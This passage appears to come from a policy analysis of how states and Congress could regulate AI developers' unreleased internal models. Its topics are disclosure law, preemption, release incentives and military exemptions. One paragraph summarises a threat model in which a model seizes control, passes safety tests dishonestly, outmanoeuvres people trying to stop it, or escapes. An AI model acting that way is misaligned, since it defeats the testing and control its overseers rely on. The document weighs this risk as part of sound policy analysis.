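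The closest precedent for a report on internal risks comes from climate law. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged two California laws that make large companies report emissions and climate risks (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked the requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and the financial risks of climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished past facts from predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern AI.

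By analogy, California could more safely ask Lab Q for its training compute, test scores and past incidents than for an opinion on how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. The summaries of internal use that the state already requires are closer to such an opinion. Lab Q could also argue, as OpenAI could not, that its report is not commercial speech because it offers no product for the public to compare. A court might agree and apply strict scrutiny. California could answer that investors need the information, an interest the court accepted for emissions, but Lab Q's investors can demand it themselves before investing billions.

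Confidential filing would not fully solve this problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services assess how they might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports would have gone to the state in confidence. Judging content is closer to the core of free speech than judging whether a model can hack, so Lab Q might still lose. A duty to secure the weights or monitor agents is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it regulates conduct. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. A state may therefore find it easier to require a safety measure than a public safety report.

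### State laws and interstate business

Opponents can also argue that one state's rules burden business across the country. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. California can regulate Lab Q's research even more easily because the research happens in California. A lab with no ties to the state would have a much better case against its rules.

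Congress could stop states from regulating unreleased models. The House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Rules for unreleased models are almost by definition rules about development. If the federal definition of a large developer left out companies without revenue, Lab Q would lose its few duties under California law and have no federal duties in their place.

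### How a trigger changes the decision to release

Safety duties that begin only at release make it relatively cheaper to keep a model secret. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a new kind of model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Suppose a company could earn $50 million by releasing a model but would lose $40 million because rivals would learn from it. The table adds $20 million in testing costs under three different rules.

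| When the company must pay for the tests | Gain from releasing, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Never | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Only if it releases the model | 50 − 40 − 20 = −10 |
| Whether or not it releases the model | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Only if the model stays unreleased | 50 − 40 + 20 = 30 |

Under the second rule, the company would lose money by releasing the model, so it keeps the model to itself. The last rule pushes it to release the model sooner, perhaps before it is safe for customers. If the duty to test applies from training onwards, whether or not the company releases the model, the tests don't affect that decision. SB 27 would affect it, because a developer would have to wait before using a new model for AI research but could serve customers in the meantime.

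Such incentives matter mainly for companies that are undecided about releasing a model. Lab Q has no plan to release anything, so 20 million dollars of tests at launch would hardly explain its silence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) points out that companies with products may earn more from more capable models, which makes any delay for transparency more expensive. These companies may therefore be more tempted to skip transparency work as their models become more powerful.

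### Whether to release early or keep a model inside

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026, argues that delaying public release can itself be harmful. It appeared on a blog of the AI Futures Project, which is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The post's main concern is a model that seizes control, either for its own goals or for a small group of people. If each model builds its successor, the final model's goals depend on the earlier models. By the time the final model is ready for release, it may be able to pass safety tests dishonestly, outmanoeuvre people who want to stop it, or escape.

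A check at public release would then come too late. Delaying release would also leave everyone outside the company with weaker models and less idea of what is coming. Wide release lets outside researchers study a model, gives more people the means to defend themselves and prevents one company from being the only one with its abilities. The author therefore opposes delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. In a footnote, the author goes further and suggests releasing models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research.

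The author acknowledges that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the near term, but says its effect over roughly one to five years is unclear. Other developers could use a released model to speed up their own research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback of early release. The author also says it might have been best to release Claude Mythos soon after its training.

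Mythos is also the best example for the opposite view, because an immediate release would have given attackers the same tool as defenders. People who support such a delay make different assumptions from the AI Futures post:

| | Release early | Keep some models inside |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Current models pose little risk of catastrophe, and wide access helps defenders | A few users could do great damage before defenders are ready |
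| Public awareness | People learn what AI can do mainly by using it | Test results and briefings can tell people enough |
| Gap between internal and public models | Dangerous, because unseen models build their successors | Useful, because it gives defenders a head start |

The risk of hacking is a strong argument for delaying release by some months, but the argument weakens once flaws are repaired or other developers catch up. The risk of biological weapons may justify a longer delay, since defence is harder. Neither risk justifies using a hidden model to build its successor, as Lab Q does, because the danger of misuse by customers gives staff no reason to use the model heavily for AI research while it is withheld. The AI Futures author worries most about this use of hidden models.

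The AI Futures post lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that may widen the gap. It does not mention that SB 53 also makes large developers review extensive internal use. The post also raises the concern that liability would delay release without affecting internal use, which it says causes no direct harm. A few weeks later, the Hugging Face intrusion showed that internal use can cause direct harm.

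A rule could let a company hold back a model indefinitely, but limit the model's use for AI research and require the company to publish its main test scores. The public would learn about the model's abilities without criminals getting access to it. A duty to publish scores would also be easier to defend in court than a duty to publish risk forecasts, because scores are facts. But publication conflicts with the secrecy that developers want. If Lab Q files everything in confidence, only officials learn about its progress.

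### Government and military developers

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, similarly warn that rules written for outside users may miss the risks of a company's own use. If the principle is right for companies, it is hard to see why governments should be exempt, since a defence ministry that trains its own model has no customers and can keep even its budget secret.

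Many AI laws nevertheless exempt military and national security work. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's AB 2013 exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal body can use. The Pentagon has been spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies, according to Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (Brennan Center, 2026). American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so any binding rule would have to come from Congress. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks Congress to put safeguards into the 2027 defence bill.

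Armed forces have a good reason to keep test results secret, because an enemy could use them, but this doesn't justify exempting their models from testing. Stolen weights would be at least as dangerous if they came from a military model, and foreign spies would be more eager to get them. Misuse by leaders could also be worse, since a government already controls police and soldiers. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, so systems can be checked without being released to the public. But a general model that writes code or plans research might never count as a weapon, so this kind of review might not cover it.

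A possible solution is an inspection office whose staff have security clearances, are independent of the project and report in secret to congressional committees. However, the same government would build, use and inspect the model, and outside courts and journalists could do little if the committees were not interested.

The exemption also needs a limit for contractors. If the Pentagon became the only outside user of Lab Q's model, an exemption for the whole model would also exempt Lab Q's own AI research. An exemption for only the military's use would keep the Pentagon's work secret and leave Lab Q responsible for what its staff do with the same model.
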